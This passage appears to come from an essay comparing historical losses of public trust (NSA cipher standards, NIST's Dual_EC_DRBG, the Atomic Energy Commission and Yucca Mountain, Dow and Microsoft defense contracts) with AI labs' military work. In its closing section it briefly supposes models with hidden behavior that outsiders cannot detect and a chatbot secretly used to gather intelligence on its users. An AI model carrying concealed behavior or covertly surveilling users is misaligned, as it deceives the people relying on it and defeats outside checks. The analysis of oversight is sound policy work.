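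*Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) describes the NSA's effort to get two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, approved by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO delegates twice voted to delay them. The proposal then fell one vote short of the required two-thirds in a ballot of countries. It advanced by a single vote in 2017, only after the Americans had dropped the weakest versions and handed out a 22-page explanation of the design. Germany, Japan and Israel still voted against it. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said, "I don't trust the designers."

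Distrust was one reason for the opposition, but delegates also complained that the NSA had not published its design work in a peer-reviewed form and that there was no obvious need for new ciphers. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported both methods because nobody had broken them, although he thought trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". He could rely on public attempts to break the methods even though his colleagues no longer trusted their source.

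#### The review and what NIST changed

At NIST's request, seven outside experts from companies, universities and a standards body examined its records. Their assessments appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor in one of NIST's standards, but saw no sign that NIST had known. He thought NIST had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgment. NIST had no expert in the relevant mathematics on staff at the time, so it had little basis for disagreeing. One NIST employee told the panel that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to publish a standard that could contain one.

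The Visiting Committee advised NIST to develop standards more openly, hire more cryptographers and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) reported that it had removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of its revised standard and put another $6 million into cryptographic work. It promised to publish comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prohibited this. It also planned an appeals process, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures. It began to review its written agreement with the NSA but kept consulting the agency.

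Suspicion of one standard spread to others. NIST also recommends a set of curves for digital signatures, which the NSA generated from starting numbers it chose. Felten calculated that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have found one by trying about a million starting numbers. There was no evidence that it had done so, and NIST knew of no successful attack on the curves. Felten still recommended that NIST generate new curves in public, because users could not rule out such a weakness.

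Such suspicions can be wrong. In the 1970s the NSA made unexplained changes to part of the design of an earlier standard, the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders feared that the changes had weakened it. Years later, academic cryptographers discovered a powerful new form of attack and realized that the changes protected against it. However, the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken the standard.

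In the summer of 2026, thirteen years after the Snowden leaks, the NSA's support for a proposal was still enough to start a dispute among cryptographers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical rules for the internet, was considering a specification for using a new encryption method without an older one as a backup. In the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Dukhovni (2026) replied to a critic that the document would only describe how to use the method for those who wanted it, and would not carry a recommendation.

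### Weapons, reactors and nuclear waste

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a more obvious conflict of interest. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over part of the AEC's work, a 1954 law gave the AEC three jobs: to continue making nuclear weapons, to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from radiation. The AEC tried to keep reactors safe without imposing rules so strict that they would hold back the industry, and the *History* says its programs soon attracted criticism.

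All of this was public, since Congress had written the three jobs into law. The commission separated its regulators from its promoters internally in 1961 and moved them to different premises in 1963. In 1973 it asked for a legal separation. President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission on October 11, 1974, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two agencies that eventually inherited its work. The NRC took over safety regulation the following January. Weapons and energy research went to a second agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

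The best evidence on trust comes from the dispute over where to bury the country's nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site and put the Department of Energy in charge. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, by Slovic, Flynn and Layman, describes a 1989 telephone survey of more than 2,500 people. Nationally, 68% disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents or serious problems promptly and fully. In Nevada, 69% would have voted against the repository, and by March 1991 that had risen to 80%. Most technical experts believed that the waste could be buried safely.

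Slovic and colleagues trace the distrust of the Department of Energy partly to nuclear weapons. The public first learned of nuclear energy from the bombing of Hiroshima. The department's weapons plants had mishandled radioactive waste for decades, and the cleanup was expected to cost more than $150 billion. People had also recently learned that a weapons plant at Hanford, Washington, released huge amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s. The department's poor record with military waste was relevant evidence about its competence and candor when it asked to bury civilian waste.

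The weapons themselves may have mattered less than that record. The survey team asked 3,334 people what first came to mind when they thought of a nuclear waste repository, and collected exactly 10,000 answers. More than half were negative, with "dangerous" the most common. Only 232, or 2.3%, concerned war, weapons or the military. These answers don't settle the matter, because someone who said "death" may have been thinking of Hiroshima.

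Distrust seems to have made people more afraid of the repository. *Public opposition to the siting of the high-level nuclear waste repository* used a separate 1988 Nevada survey and found a strong relationship between political trust and perceived risk. Flynn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository*, modeled the relationships among trust, perceived risk and expected economic effects. Each study used survey data from a single point in time, so neither can rule out that fear of the repository led people to distrust whoever was proposing it.

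Neither attempt at repair did much for trust in Nevada. The 1974 law moved safety regulation to a separate agency, the NRC, which did not build weapons or promote the nuclear industry. Yet when researchers asked Nevadans whom they trusted to do what was right about Yucca Mountain, the NRC ranked among the three least trusted bodies, along with the Department of Energy and Congress. Trust in the NRC fell between 1989 and 1991. Many Nevadans evidently did not see the regulator as on their side, though separating the roles may still have improved safety and may have helped the NRC's reputation elsewhere.

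The Department of Energy then admitted, in November 1989, that it was dissatisfied with its technical work on the site, and it promised to start again under close outside scrutiny. Slovic and colleagues called it naive to try to regain confidence by reorganizing and promising better science, and trust in the department kept falling over the next two years. Kasperson (2011) later gave Congress six recommendations for rebuilding trust in nuclear waste management, including a standing advisory committee of social scientists.

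### Companies that sold openly to the military

The CIA, the NSA and the Atomic Energy Commission were all government agencies. Private companies with military customers are closer to AI labs in legal form, and two of them had very different experiences.

Dow Chemical, best known to shoppers for Saran Wrap, made napalm for the US military from 1965 to 1969. Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns. Napalm made up less than 1% of Dow's sales, but photographs of burned Vietnamese civilians made it notorious, and students on many campuses tried to keep Dow's recruiters away. In October 1967, police at the University of Wisconsin clubbed protesters who were blocking Dow's job interviews. Dow said that it supplied the Pentagon and did not make policy.

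Dow lost the contract to a lower bidder in 1969, but its bad name lasted longer. In 1985 it launched a large advertising campaign, with the slogan "Dow lets you do great things", to improve its image. By then people had other reasons to dislike the company, including pollution and its part in making the herbicide Agent Orange, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from napalm. The evidence is also mostly about protests, which show how strongly some people felt but not how many agreed with them. (The Massachusetts Institute of Technology faced similar protests over its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, and made it independent in 1973. There is even less evidence of what that did for the university's reputation.)

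The protesters mostly objected to what napalm did to people. Dow had not promised to stay out of weapons or misled anyone about what it was selling. Someone could refuse to work for the company on moral grounds and still believe the labels on its household products. The Dow case therefore shows a loss of approval but provides little evidence about whether people believed the company's safety claims.

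Microsoft is a counterexample. In November 2018 it won a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets intended to make soldiers more effective in combat. Some employees demanded that it cancel the contract, but it refused. A few months later Microsoft came ninth of 100 companies in the Axios Harris Poll 100, the reputation ranking in which Anthropic came 15th in 2026. In 2021 the Army agreed to a production contract for the headsets worth up to $21.9 billion, and in 2022 Microsoft won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. Microsoft was in the poll's top ten again in 2025.

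SpaceX shows that a company's reputation can depend little on its defense work. It ranked fifth for reputation in 2021, when it was already launching military satellites, but had fallen far down the list by 2025. Its military business grew over those years, but a more likely explanation for the fall is that its chief executive, Elon Musk, became one of the most divisive people in American politics.

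These rankings measure general reputation, not whether people believe a company's promises. Most people know Microsoft through Windows and Office and may never have heard of the headsets. But the rankings show that a company can hold very large defense contracts and keep a good reputation for years.

### Which feature did the damage

| Case | Secrecy | Deception | Conflict of roles | Outside checks | What happened to trust |
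|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA vaccination drive | Complete, until a newspaper exposed it | Yes, of parents and health workers | Medical care was cover for spying | None | Vaccination fell where Islamist parties were strong, then partly recovered |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The NSA's aims were secret, but the mathematics was public | Very probably, by the NSA | The NSA both protects and breaks encryption | Researchers found the flaw years before NIST acted | Lasting suspicion of the NSA; damage to NIST |
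| Atomic Energy Commission and its successors | Heavy at the weapons plants | Large radiation releases stayed hidden for decades | One body made weapons, promoted reactors and regulated them until 1975 | Weak at first; a separate regulator from 1975 | Two in three Americans doubted that the Department of Energy would disclose accidents |
| Dow | Little | None apparent over napalm | Little | Press coverage of the war | Campus protests and a poor image |
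| Microsoft | Some work is classified, but the main contracts are public | None apparent | Little | Ordinary press and congressional scrutiny | Good reputation in 2019 and 2025 |

Trust fell most clearly where people learned that an organization had hidden something about the thing it was asking them to rely on. Parents found out that a vaccination team had been working for spies, and cryptographers found out that a security standard probably had a hole in it. People near the weapons plants learned that the plants had released radiation without telling them. Selling to the military was evidently not enough to destroy trust, and secrecy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Microsoft has a military customer and does classified work but didn't suffer the same loss.

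Secrecy and conflicts of interest still contributed, because the conflicts gave each organization a reason to mislead people and secrecy let it do so for years. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of secrecy, conflicts of interest and deception, especially since deception never occurred without the other two. The nuclear case is the hardest to interpret, since Nevadans had reason to oppose the repository simply because it would bring nuclear waste to their state.

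Deception also made people doubt claims that were true. Pakistani parents refused polio vaccines that had no connection to the CIA, and cryptographers questioned curves in which nobody had found a flaw. In both cases, people's suspicion spread from the false claim to its source, or to anything resembling that source. By contrast, learning that Dow made a terrible weapon gave its critics no particular reason to think that it lied.

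If AI labs follow the same pattern, an openly announced Pentagon contract should do limited damage to belief in a lab's other safety commitments, though the lab may lose a good deal of approval. Proof that a lab had secretly broken a promise for a government customer could damage belief in all of its safety commitments.

### How far the cases resemble AI labs

The vaccination ruse is the most alarming comparison but also the least close. The equivalent would be a lab secretly using its consumer chatbot to gather intelligence on the people who confide in it, and none of the disputes over the labs' contracts has involved evidence of that. Pakistan also had an armed movement eager to spread the story in places where many people distrusted the mainstream press. But labs have rivals and political opponents who would publicize a scandal, and one lab's deception could reduce trust in others that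 had done nothing wrong, as Afridi's reduced trust in ordinary vaccinators.

NIST's experience is closer to the AI labs' situation. Labs rely on security agencies for knowledge they lack, as Anthropic did when the government's nuclear specialists tested Claude. Such an agency can make a product safer, but it may also want things the public would not. The resemblance is closest for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST and tests the labs' models. If people suspected that the center was lenient with models the military wanted, its test results would lose much of their value, even if the suspicion was wrong.

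AI models are harder for outsiders to check than cryptographic standards. Anyone with the right training could study Dual_EC_DRBG, and researchers found the possible trapdoor that way eight years before the Snowden leaks. They cannot study a model on a classified network, and even with full access they could not prove that it has no hidden behavior. The NSA also wanted a weakness in a standard that everyone might use, while the Pentagon has mainly asked for fewer restrictions on its own copies of the models. A permissive military version of ChatGPT does not make the public version less safe, as long as the two really are separate.

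AI labs have the same conflict of roles as the Atomic Energy Commission, even without defense work, because each lab sells its models and also decides whether they are safe enough to release. A military customer gives a lab another reason to release them. Unlike the commission, a lab has no legal power over its industry and has competitors that may expose its mistakes. It also has no decades-long record of contamination, though perhaps only because AI is new.

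Dow and Microsoft are the businesses most like the AI labs, but neither built its reputation on promises to restrain its own technology. A lab that advertises its red lines gives people specific promises to judge it by, so it has more to lose than Microsoft did if people discover that it secretly broke one.

To repair trust, the Department of Energy asked people to believe that it would do better, and trust in it kept falling. The NSA explained the design of its ciphers and dropped the versions that worried people most. The ciphers then passed another round of voting, even though several delegates trusted the agency no more than before. A lab can't publish its classified work, but it could let cleared outsiders read its contracts, or let independent testers confirm that its public models do not share the military version's settings.
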